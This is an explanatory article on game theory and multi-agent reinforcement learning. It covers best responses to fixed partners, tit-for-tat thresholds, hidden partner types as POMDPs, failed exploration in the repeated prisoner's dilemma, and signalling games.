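# Learning a best response to a fixed partner, and why exploration fails when the partner is partly hidden

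## What a best response is, and what changes when the partner is hidden

In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns a player the highest expected payoff against a given policy of the other player. A policy gives the probability of each action for every possible history of observations. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, while "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

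Best responses also give a simple way to train an agent. The trainer fixes the co-player's policy, and the agent searches for the policy that earns the most reward against it. A co-player can be a partner, with whom cooperation is possible, or an opponent, whose interests conflict with the agent's. Because the co-player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent decision problem, and the ordinary methods for such problems apply.

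Finding a best response is harder when the agent cannot observe everything about its partner that affects its own payoff. To respond well, it then has to learn what kind of partner it has, sometimes by taking actions that lower its reward in the short run. An agent that never takes those actions can settle on a poor policy even when its partner is willing to cooperate.

### Games, policies and payoffs

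The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3; if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who both respond optimally earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

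In a repeated game, players play the same small game round after round and can remember what happened. An action can therefore change how the co-player behaves later, which can make cooperation worthwhile. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a computer tournament to explain how reciprocity could get started among selfish organisms. The best-known reciprocating policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous action.

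A stochastic game adds a state of the world, such as the positions of two robots in a kitchen. The rewards depend on the state and on both players' actions, and so do the chances of moving to each next state. A repeated game is the special case with only one state. In the notation of Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, lightly simplified to two players, agent $i$ with policy $\pi_i$ facing a co-player $j$ with policy $\pi_j$ has the expected discounted payoff

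$$u_i(s;\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{i,t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

where $s$ is the starting state, $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward in round $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=0.8$, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a tenth of the same reward now. A policy $\pi_i$ is a best response to $\pi_j$ if, from every starting state, no other policy has a higher $u_i$. The comparison includes policies with unlimited memory.

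### How fixing the co-player removes the game

Suppose first that the co-player is memoryless: it looks at the current state and ignores the past. When the agent takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the co-player takes action $a_j$ with some probability $\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$ that does not change over time. The agent can therefore average the co-player out of both the rewards and the movement between states:

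$$R'(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

$$T'(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j)$$

Here $R_i$ and $T$ are the game's own rewards and transition probabilities. What remains is a Markov decision process (MDP), a one-agent problem with a visible state, in which the current state and action settle the odds of everything that follows. The co-player survives only as part of the environment's noise. The best achievable value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation,

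$$V(s)=\max_{a_i}\Big[R'(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V(s')\Big]$$

and an agent that picks the maximising action in every state is playing a best response. Zhu and Lin's first theorem follows directly: against memoryless co-players, some memoryless policy is a best response, and it need not randomise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that policy is permanent defection, because nothing the agent does can affect a co-player that ignores the past.

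If the co-player remembers the last $K$ rounds, its next action depends on those rounds as well as on the current state, so the agent adds them to its own state. After each round, the newest round replaces the oldest. With these enlarged states the problem is again an MDP, and Zhu and Lin prove that a deterministic policy with the same $K$ rounds of memory is a best response. If several co-players have memories of different lengths, the agent needs a memory as long as the longest of them. Wang and Lin (2019) had earlier built the same kind of MDP for repeated games in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*.

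The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, $K$. Two players with two actions each can produce $4^K$ windows, which is 4 for one remembered round, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten. The partner's actual memory is often much smaller than the window. No finite window can capture a "grim trigger" player, who cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever, because that defection may have happened arbitrarily long ago. But one bit is enough to record whether it has happened, and the agent can use that bit as its state.

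A co-player is "fixed" here if its rule does not change, however much its behaviour does. Even a co-player that learns during the match counts as fixed if it follows a single learning procedure throughout, though the agent may then need the whole history as its state. The reduction fails when training changes the co-player's policy from one match to the next. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this happens in every run where both sides learn at once.

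### Tit-for-tat, worked through

Against tit-for-tat, the agent only needs to track its own last move, which tit-for-tat will copy next. This gives two states. When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the agent can cooperate, earning 3 and staying in that state, or defect, earning 5 and moving to the state where tit-for-tat is about to defect. In that second state, the agent can defect, earning 1 and staying there, or cooperate, earning 0 and returning to the first state.

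With two states and two actions there are just four deterministic memoryless policies. Since tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, they produce only three patterns of play, and one of these must be a best response:

- Always cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a total of $3/(1-\gamma)$.
- Always defecting earns 5 once and then 1 forever, for a total of $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of $5/(1-\gamma^2)$.

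| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 | Alternate |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | Cooperate or alternate |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 | Cooperate |

Cooperation does at least as well as alternation when $3/(1-\gamma)\geq 5/(1-\gamma^2)$. Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma^2$ gives $3(1+\gamma)\geq 5$, or $\gamma\geq 2/3$. Permanent defection is the best response only when $\gamma<1/4$, and alternation is the best response when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 2/3.

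With these payoffs, always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat only when $\gamma \ge 2/3$. Comparing cooperation only with permanent defection gives a threshold of $1/2$, which is correct for grim trigger. It is too low for tit-for-tat, which forgives after one round of punishment, so an agent can gain by alternating between defection and cooperation. Garrido-Merchán solves the two-state MDP numerically at $\gamma=0.6$ and finds that alternation is optimal. Zhu and Lin remark in passing that two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium, which with these payoffs is also true only from $\gamma=2/3$ upwards.

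### When the co-player could be one of several types

So far the agent has known which policy it faces. Suppose instead that the co-player's policy is drawn at random from a list before the match, with known probabilities, and stays fixed throughout. Game theorists call each policy on the list a type. The agent sees the state and everyone's actions, but not which policy was drawn.

Zhu and Lin show that this turns the agent's task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a one-agent problem in which part of the state is out of sight. The state now has a visible part (the environment and the last $K$ rounds) and a hidden part (the type), and the hidden part stays constant throughout the match. The agent can keep a belief $b(m)$, its current probability that the co-player is of type $m$, and update it by Bayes' rule after seeing the co-player take action $a_j$:

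$$b_{\text{new}}(m)=\frac{b(m)\,\pi_m(a_j\mid h,s)}{\sum_{n}b(n)\,\pi_n(a_j\mid h,s)}$$

where $h$ stands for the remembered rounds and $\pi_m$ for the policy of type $m$. Types that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

In the same example, let $\gamma=0.8$, and let the co-player be either tit-for-tat or an unconditional cooperator. The agent's best response is to always defect against the unconditional cooperator, for a total of 25, and to always cooperate against tit-for-tat, for a total of 15. But the two types behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so its belief about which one it faces doesn't change until it defects.

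An agent can test its partner by defecting once, cooperating in the second round while it waits to see the reaction, and then playing whatever is best against the type it has identified. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14.6. Against the unconditional cooperator the total is 23.4. Steady cooperation would earn 15 against either type, so the test loses 0.4 if the partner is tit-for-tat and gains 8.4 if it is not. The test is therefore worth running if the chance of an unconditional cooperator exceeds 1 in 22. This is exploration, an action that looks worse now but raises later payoffs through what it reveals. Maximising expected payoff is enough to produce it here, without an added bonus for curiosity.

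The agent's payoff can depend on whether the co-player's type persists across rounds. Zhu and Lin show that replacing the list of types with a single "average" co-player, which redraws its type every round, changes the payoff in general, even though it would bring back the simple MDP. They state an equivalence for repeated games with memoryless types, but their proof covers only agents that also ignore the past. Suppose the agent earns 1 for matching the co-player's action, and the co-player either always plays A or always plays B, with equal chances. An agent with a memory learns the type in one round and matches in every round after that. If the co-player instead redraws its type each round, the agent can't do better than an average of half a point per round.

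### How hard the hidden case is

The POMDP is much harder to solve than the MDPs above. Zhu and Lin prove that the best response to a mixture of finite-memory policies need not have finite memory, and that computing it is as hard as solving contextual MDPs, in which a hidden context drawn at the start sets the rules. For general POMDPs with an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy reaches a given payoff. Undecidability is only conjectured for contextual MDPs, which is why Zhu and Lin write in the conference version of the paper (2026) that the best response is "possibly even not computable".

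*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies the same structure under another name and reports that exact planning over a finite number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, even for someone who knows every type's rules. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) recounts that general finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so by this measure planning is no easier when the hidden state is a type that never changes.

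There is some evidence against the conjecture for infinite play. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, studies goals that specify which events recur forever and that must be met with probability one in every possible environment. Whether such a goal can be met is decidable when the hidden environment is fixed, but undecidable for general POMDPs. This does not settle the conjecture, because these goals differ from discounted payoff.

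An agent may still get close to the optimum even when the problem is hard in the worst case. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.8$, everything after the fiftieth round adds less than 0.0004 to the total payoff, so a planner can ignore it. Kwon and colleagues note that standard approximate planners work when there are few types, although their running time grows exponentially with the number of types. They also show that with $M$ equally likely types and non-negative rewards, the best policy that ignores history earns at least $1/M$ of the optimum.

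### Private observations and unseen memory

A partner can be hidden because its type is unknown, but also because its actions depend on observations the agent never receives, such as the partner's hand in a card game. Garrido-Merchán uses a rescue problem in which this effect is easy to compute. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 together if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty $p$ if they split up.

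Suppose that a fixed partner always follows its own signal and that the agent's signal points left. The victim is then on the left with probability 0.8, and the partner's signal also points left with probability 0.68. With a penalty of $p$, going left has an expected score of $6+0.32p$ and going right has $0.68p$. Following the signal is the best response for any penalty, but its expected score falls from 5.36 when $p=-2$ to −0.4 when $p=-20$. The agent knows its partner's policy but not the signal that the policy takes as input.

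These inputs accumulate over many rounds. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) describes the resulting POMDP for a team. Its hidden state contains the world's state and every observation the other agents have received, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with time. The method avoids this growth by giving each agent a finite controller, a small machine with a fixed number of internal nodes. The best-responding agent then needs a belief about the world's state and each teammate's current node, instead of everything its teammates have observed.

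The remaining kind of hiddenness is unseen memory, which, unlike a type, changes during play. For example, a partner might respond to a defection by privately drawing a number of rounds to punish it. The agent may know this rule and see every action, and still not know how many rounds of punishment remain. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also have a memory, but anyone who knows their rules can work out its contents from the public record. That memory can still be hidden from an agent whose policy takes in only the current state, with no record of past rounds. Such an agent cannot tell whether tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or defect, so a problem that would be an MDP for an agent with that record becomes a POMDP.

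### Oracles, learners and the best-response gap

A best-response oracle is a procedure that takes the partner's policy and returns an exact or approximate best response to it. If the partner's type is hidden, the oracle receives the possible types and their probabilities, but not which type was drawn. Solving the two-state MDP for tit-for-tat is an example of an exact oracle. Because the partner's rule is given, the solver can work out that cooperating once after a defection will make the partner cooperate again.

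A learner has no such description, so it has to discover how its partner responds by acting and observing the results. To find out that tit-for-tat forgives, it must at some point cooperate while its partner is defecting, receive a reward of 0, and then keep cooperating long enough to receive rewards of 3 again.

In practice the two roles overlap. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, a method that builds a collection of policies for each player by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to the policies already there. Each "oracle" is a reinforcement learning run against frozen co-players. It can play as many games as the budget allows but has no access to the co-players' rules, so the best response it returns will not account for anything its exploration missed.

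Kwon and colleagues prove that when an agent must learn the rules of $M$ hidden types from scratch, the number of episodes it needs to find even an approximately optimal policy can grow as $(SA)^M$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, ignoring constants, that is 8,000 episodes for three types and 3.2 million for five. An oracle that already knows the rules needs no episodes, only computation. The bound describes the worst case, and the same paper shows that far fewer episodes are enough under certain conditions, chiefly that the types behave differently enough to tell apart.

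To measure how far an agent falls short, one subtracts what it earns from what a best response would have earned against the same co-player:

$$\text{gap}(\pi_i;\pi_j)=\max_{\pi}u_i(s;\pi,\pi_j)-u_i(s;\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

This best-response gap is never negative. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat at $\gamma=0.8$ earns 9 where 15 was available, a gap of 6. (Exploitability, the related measure for games of pure conflict, instead asks how much a best-responding opponent could win from the agent.)

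When the partner's type is hidden, an agent can be judged against the best response to the type actually drawn or against the best response to the whole list of possible types. The second is the best that an agent can do without knowing the type. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a study of agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, notes that a best response to a population of partners may earn less with one of them than a policy specialised for that partner, and attributes the difference to the reward lost while adapting during play. The testing agent from the earlier example falls 0.4 short of the specialist against tit-for-tat and 1.6 short against the unconditional cooperator. No policy can bring both gaps to zero, because the two specialists make different first moves.

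A gap of zero also doesn't show that the pair is doing well, because the measure takes the co-player as given. An agent that always defects against a partner that always defects has a gap of zero, but at $\gamma=0.8$ each earns 5, while mutual cooperation would earn each of them 15. In the rescue problem with the penalty of −20, two rescuers who follow their signals are each playing a best response and score −0.4 on average, while a pair that ignored the signals and always went left would score 0.

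## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: learners that never discover a partner's willingness to cooperate

Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after the learner cooperates once without reward. Other fixed partners cooperate only after a longer sequence of moves, each of which lowers the learner's reward, so a learner that judges moves by their immediate payoff has no reason to finish the sequence.

### A partner that waits for three cooperations

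A stricter version of tit-for-tat defects at the start and cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last three rounds. With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), an agent that always defects against this partner earns 1 per round. To get the partner to cooperate, the agent must first cooperate for three rounds while the partner defects, earning 0 each time instead of 1. From the fourth round on, both players cooperate and the agent earns 3 per round, 2 more than by always defecting, so it makes up the 3 lost points within two rounds.

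With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.8$, always cooperating is the best response and has a value of 7.68 from the start, compared with 5 for always defecting. This policy needs no memory, so the only difficulty is finding it.

Suppose that a learner mostly defects but cooperates at random 5% of the time, a common way to make a learner explore. If it cooperates with probability $p$ in each round, the average wait for $n$ cooperations in a row is

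$$\frac{1-p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}$$

If the learner cooperates with probability $p=0.05$ in each round, it takes an average of 20 rounds to cooperate once, 420 to cooperate twice in a row and about 8,400 to cooperate three times in a row. Even then it will probably learn the wrong lesson, because when the partner finally cooperates, the learner still has a 95% chance of defecting. If it defects, it earns 5, the highest payoff in the game, and the partner goes back to defecting. To earn the reward of 3 for mutual cooperation even once, the learner must cooperate four times in a row, which takes about 168,000 rounds on average.

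More randomness shortens the wait but does not make cooperation look attractive. A learner that cooperates half the time takes 14 rounds on average to cooperate three times in a row. But its partner cooperates in only one round in eight, and the learner averages 0.94 points per round, slightly less than it would earn by always defecting. The learner has to try cooperating for several rounds in a row and judge the result as a whole.

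### Two learners with different ways of exploring

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tested two general-purpose learners against partners of this kind. Their prisoner's dilemma is the same except that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5.

One learner, AIξ, is a Bayesian planner. It assumes that the partner's next action depends only on what both players did in the last round, with unknown probabilities. It estimates those probabilities by Laplace's rule:

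$$P(\text{partner cooperates next})=\frac{N_C+1}{N_C+N_D+2}$$

Here $N_C$ and $N_D$ count how often the partner has cooperated and defected after the same pair of actions. The planner then looks eight rounds ahead, considers every combination of its own moves and the partner's replies, and picks the move with the highest expected total. It also updates its estimates along each branch, so its plans account for what a move might reveal. Each round of lookahead multiplies the number of branches by four, giving 65,536 for eight rounds.

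The planner does not know the payoffs at first. To encourage it to try unfamiliar moves, Poland and Hutter let it consider a payoff of 16 possible, although the game has no such payoff. They also shortened the lookahead by one round after each move, from eight down to two, and then reset it to eight. They did this because a planner with a constant lookahead can begin an exploratory sequence and abandon it one round later, when the new horizon makes a different plan look better.

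The other learner, "follow or explore", chooses among 16 fixed policies, which Poland and Hutter call experts. Each expert is a table with one action for each of the four outcomes of the last round. The method either picks an expert at random or follows the one with the best estimated record, with some noise added. The chosen expert then plays for a block of rounds, and the blocks grow longer. Poland and Hutter credit de Farias and Megiddo with observing that a learner must judge an expert over several rounds when the co-player reacts to the learner's actions.

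Always cooperating is one of the 16 experts, so a long enough block that follows it will contain three cooperations in a row. Starting from mutual defection, four rounds of cooperation earn 3 points against the three-step partner, while four rounds of defection earn 4. Over five rounds, cooperation earns 6 and defection earns 5, so cooperation starts to look better once blocks last five rounds. In the experiments, block number $\tau$ lasted about $\tau^{0.24}$ rounds, so blocks reached that length after roughly 3,000 rounds of play.

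### The planner gives up one step too early

The planner played matches of 100 rounds. It quickly learned to defect against a partner that moved at random, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a two-step version that waits for two cooperations in a row. It never learned to cooperate with the three-step version. Follow or explore played matches of 20,000 rounds and learned much more slowly, but it learned to cooperate with the three-step partner and with even more demanding ones.

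Laplace's rule explains part of the planner's failure. Before any evidence, the planner puts the chance that a defecting partner will respond to cooperation at 1/2. After one unrewarded cooperation the estimate falls to 1/3, and after two it falls to 1/4, just before the third cooperation would have worked. The planner cannot represent a partner that counts to three. The closest it can come is a partner that forgives with a fixed probability each time. (Poland and Hutter give this probability as about 0.57 for the three-step partner, but an average wait of three rounds corresponds to 1/3.)

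Poland and Hutter emphasise the depth of planning required. To discover that cooperating three times is worthwhile, the planner must follow a branch of its search tree whose estimated probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence. It must then search an exponentially large tree below that branch before the predicted rewards make up for the low probability. More computing power would allow a deeper search, but that search would also fail against a partner that required a few more cooperations.

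Both methods have theoretical guarantees, but these are of little use for these matches. The planner's average payoff approaches the optimum in every environment in its model class, provided that some single policy can achieve this in all of them. But the theorem does not cover a planner that looks only eight rounds ahead, and the three-step partner is outside the model class. For follow or explore, Poland and Hutter bound the average loss per round, relative to any one of the $n$ experts, by a term of order $n^2T^{-1/10}$ after $T$ rounds. With 16 experts, and ignoring constants, this term falls below the largest possible loss only after about $10^{24}$ rounds. In the experiments, follow or explore succeeded within 20,000 rounds, which could not have been predicted from the theorem.

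### Other games, and learners facing each other

Poland and Hutter ran the same learners in four other games. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 2 each if both chase rabbits. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3. The planner failed even with the two-step partner, because each unrewarded attempt at cooperation loses 2 points, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. When it looked nine rounds ahead instead of eight, it succeeded with the two-step partner but not the three-step one. With the constant lookahead, nine rounds weren't enough for either partner.

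In chicken, each player wants the other to do the work. A defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who earns 1; two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. If they meet, the one who gets their way earns 4 and the other earns 2; if they don't, both earn nothing. For both games, Poland and Hutter built a stubborn co-player that gives way only after the learner has insisted three times in a row. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ.

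| Game | Fixed co-player | Bayesian planner | Follow or explore | The two against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates after three cooperations | Keeps defecting | Learns to cooperate | Mostly mutual defection |
| Stag hunt | Cooperates after three cooperations | Keeps defecting | Learns to cooperate | Mutual cooperation in almost half the runs |
| Chicken | Gives way after three defections | Gives in | Gets its way | Planner usually gets its way |
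| Battle of the sexes | Gives way after three refusals | Gives in | Gets its way | Planner always gets its way |
| Matching pennies | Alternates predictably | Exploits the pattern | Exploits the pattern | Even in the long run |

Settling on an action quickly helps the planner against another learner. Follow or Explore begins by playing almost at random, so in chicken and the battle of the sexes the planner soon settles on its preferred action, and Follow or Explore adapts to it. Settling quickly hurts the planner against a stubborn fixed co-player, because it gives in before it finds out that the co-player would have yielded.

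Two copies of the same learner did not reliably find cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical planners make the same move in every round, so neither sees how the other responds when their moves differ. Giving them different planning depths removed this symmetry, but they still did not learn to cooperate. Two copies of follow or explore usually ended in mutual defection, although in the stag hunt they cooperated in almost half the runs. Both methods model a partner that reacts to recent moves, whereas another learner reacts to the whole history of the match.

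### Keeping more than one model of the partner

Deeper planning does not help a learner that has already ruled out the right explanation. Suppose a learner has defected for 100 rounds and its partner has defected every time. The simplest model that fits is a partner that always defects, and the best response to it is to keep defecting, which produces more of the same evidence. The three-step partner would have produced the same record, but a learner with only one model has no reason to test for that partner.

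Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, gave a learner that models its co-player a strategy for exploring the co-player's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model-building agent outperformed non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and adding exploration improved its performance significantly. In 1998 they replaced the single model with a mixed model, a weighted set of possible co-players consistent with the past behaviour. The agent looks ahead and values each action both for its long-run payoff and for what it would reveal about the co-player. This method outperformed other ways of exploring in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

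Even with a mixed model, an agent may do better not to test its partner. Suppose the partner is either an unconditional defector or the three-step partner, with the original payoffs. The test takes four cooperative moves, because the agent must choose its fourth move before it sees whether the first three have changed the partner's behaviour. At $\gamma=0.8$, the test loses 2.95 points against the unconditional defector and gains 2.68 against the three-step partner, so the agent should try it only if it gives the three-step partner a probability above 52%. At $\gamma=0.95$, where later rewards count for more, the threshold falls to about 10%. An impatient agent may therefore be right not to test, even if its partner would have cooperated.

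Chakraborty and Stone later introduced an algorithm with a guarantee for such exploration in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*. With high probability, it achieves close to the best possible payoff in any repeated game against an opponent with bounded memory.

### Weighing the cost of finding out

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the Bayesian approach to agents that do not know the rules of the game either. Their agent's belief $b$ covers the possible games, the possible policies of the co-player, the current state and whatever history it needs to predict the co-player. The value of an action is

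$$Q(a_i,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(b')\mid a_i,b\big],\qquad V(b)=\max_{a_i}Q(a_i,b)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the result. The term $V(b')$ already includes the value of what the action reveals.

Solving these equations exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. The first looks one step ahead and then treats the agent's beliefs as fixed. The second samples a few possible games, computes each action's value in each one, and gives every action a bonus for the chance that learning its true value would change the agent's decision. If $Q_1$ is the estimated value of the current favourite, learning that another action has value $q$ brings a gain of $\max(0,\,q-Q_1)$.

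Suppose the favourite is worth 20 in all five sampled games, while an alternative is worth 15 on average but 50 in one game. Learning that this game is the true one would gain 30, so the alternative's bonus is 30/5 = 6. This raises its score to 21, above the favourite's 20, so the agent tries it. The bonus is optimistic because the method calculates it as if one try would reveal the action's exact value, whereas cooperating once with the three-step partner reveals almost nothing.

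Their main test was the penalty game, in which two players each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. Two combinations of actions give each player 10, and a third, safer one gives 2. Players who aim for different 10-point combinations receive a penalty, and all other mismatches give 0. Both players were the same kind of learner. With an average penalty of 20 and $\gamma=0.95$, the sampling method reached a 10-point combination in 25 of 30 runs, and one-step lookahead did so in 14. Three rival methods designed to seek out the best outcome found it in nearly every run, but incurred so many penalties on the way that they received less total discounted reward.

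With a penalty of 100, Bayesian agents that already had good information about the rewards settled for the safe combination in 22 and 23 of the 30 runs. They still earned much more than the rival methods, including two that reached the best combination every time. Settling for less than the best combination can therefore be the right result once the rewards lost while searching are counted. But with a penalty of 20 and $\gamma=0.75$, a general-purpose learner called WoLF-PHC earned more than the Bayesian sampling method.

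Another test, Chain World, has the same delayed reward as the three-step partner. Two players must both choose action *a* in four successive states, earning nothing, to reach a fifth state where the same choice pays 10. If both choose *b*, they earn 2 immediately and return to the start. Each action has a 10% chance of having the opposite effect. The sampling method learned the best policy in 7 of 30 runs at $\gamma=0.99$ and in 3 at $\gamma=0.75$. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the fifth state, although in two runs at $\gamma=0.75$ it got there by chance early enough to learn the best policy. The Bayesian agent explored more when future rewards counted for more, as it should, but it still missed the best policy in most runs.

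The most important feature of tit-for-tat is that it reacts to its partner's past actions, and these experiments leave that out. The theory of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier allows for such co-players, but the agents in the experiments predicted each other's actions from past frequencies in each state. An agent with such beliefs expects its own choice to cooperate or defect to have no effect on its partner's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would always see defection as the better choice, however carefully it valued information about action frequencies.

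### Making learning tasks from fixed partners

The same obstacle can serve as a test for learning algorithms. Zhu and Lin propose generating one-agent learning tasks by taking a game for several players and fixing the policies of all players but one. A small program chooses the other players' actions and returns only the learner's own observations and rewards. The designer controls the difficulty by choosing the hidden players' policies. From easiest to hardest, the options are a single memoryless policy, a single policy that remembers the last $K$ rounds, and a policy drawn at random from a set of such policies before each match. Each level requires the learner to remember or infer more than the one before.

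Zhu and Lin argue that such tasks can be arbitrarily hard to learn, whereas existing task generators mostly produce variants of similar difficulty. Their steps rank tasks by what the learner must remember or infer, which is only one source of difficulty. The three-step partner belongs to the middle group with $K=3$, yet the best response to it needs no memory. It is hard because of the run of unrewarded moves. A game with several states can also have such a run when the co-player is memoryless, as in Chain World.

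*Const-Mem*, the paper's official code, published by the GitHub user Fernadoo, contains experiments on three games. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the code computes best responses to policies from the Axelrod library, a public collection. For the repeated traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one with the lower price earns a bonus, it trains a learner whose memory can be shorter than its opponent's. The sample command gives the opponent two rounds of memory and the learner one, and trains for a million episodes. In Pursuit, a chasing game, the code trains either one learner alongside seven players with fixed policies or four learners alongside four such players. The sample commands let the learners remember four observations and the fixed-policy players eight.

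In these settings, a designer can measure how much a learner loses when its memory is too short. To measure the effect of memory alone, the designer also needs partners whose behaviour depends on all $K$ rounds. Zhu and Lin leave open how to generate such partners efficiently, since a policy with access to $K$ rounds may behave exactly like one that remembers fewer.

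## Signalling games and bridge bidding: why improving one player at a time gets stuck

A learner that keeps exploring will eventually discover that the three-step partner will cooperate, but with some other fixed partners exploration doesn't help because the learner has no better policy to find. When one player has information that the other needs, both may have to change their policies before either earns more, and an agent training against a frozen partner can change only its own.

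### A listener who ignores every signal

In the smallest example, a speaker sees one of two equally likely states, 1 or 2, and sends a listener one of two signals, X or Y. The listener sees only the signal and guesses the state. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the listener always guesses 1. It is right half the time whatever the speaker does, so every speaker policy earns 1/2, including honest signalling (X in state 1, Y in state 2). The pair could earn 1 if the speaker signalled honestly and the listener guessed 2 after Y, but the speaker can't change the listener's policy. More exploration doesn't help, because no signal affects this listener's guess. Methods that reward an agent for identifying its partner wouldn't help either, since the speaker may already know exactly how the listener behaves.

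The listener can be stuck too. If the speaker always sends X, the signal carries no information, and the listener earns 1/2 however it guesses. The two policies then form a Nash equilibrium that earns half the available reward, and each player's best-response gap is zero. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

If signals carry no penalty, the speaker loses nothing by signalling honestly, so it might do so by chance, which can break this equilibrium. Two of the speaker's four deterministic policies send different signals in the two states. A listener trained against either would learn to guess right every time, but this requires training the listener as well.

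Now suppose that the listener heeds the signal with probability $d$ and otherwise guesses 1. Honest signalling earns

$$d\cdot 1+(1-d)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+\tfrac d2$$

which is $d/2$ more than an uninformative speaker earns. When $d$ is small, this gain is hard to detect, because each round pays either 0 or 1. To see a difference of two standard errors, a learner has to try each policy for about $8/d^2$ rounds. That is 800 rounds at $d=0.1$ and 80,000 at $d=0.01$. At $d=0$, no number of rounds is enough.

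A penalty for signalling can remove the incentive even when $d$ is positive. Suppose each signal reduces the pair's reward by $c$, while silence carries no penalty and leads the listener to guess 1. Signalling in both states gains $d/2-c$, which is positive only if $d>2c$. The speaker can halve the average penalty by signalling only in state 2, since the listener guesses 1 anyway when it hears nothing. The gain is then $(d-c)/2$, which is positive if $d>c$. With a penalty of 0.1 and a listener who heeds one signal in twenty, the speaker's best response is to say nothing. Luck no longer helps much, because a speaker that signals by chance loses reward and learns to stop.

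### Speakers and listeners who learn together

Costs can also stop communication from developing when both players are learning. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, studied the two-state game with a reward of +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. The speaker speaks with probability $\alpha$, and the listener listens with probability $\beta$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that the speaker sends X in states 1 and 2, and $q_X$ and $q_Y$ the chances that the listener guesses 1 after X and after Y. With a cost of $c_A$ for speaking, the speaker's expected reward is

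$$R_A=\alpha\beta\,(p_1-p_2)(q_X-q_Y)-\alpha c_A$$

(The paper doubles the first term, which would let the reward exceed its maximum of 1.) The listener's reward is the same first term minus the cost of listening.

The first term is a product, so it stays small while either player's behaviour is nearly random. In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ started at 0.75, and the other four probabilities started at random values between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference was at most 0.2 and the initial gain from a signal was at most 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03. If signals cost more than that, the speaker learns to speak less before the signals mean anything. The listener has the same incentive to stop listening, and the less they communicate, the more slowly the meanings develop. Over 1,000 runs, the learners were less likely to end up communicating when the cost was higher.

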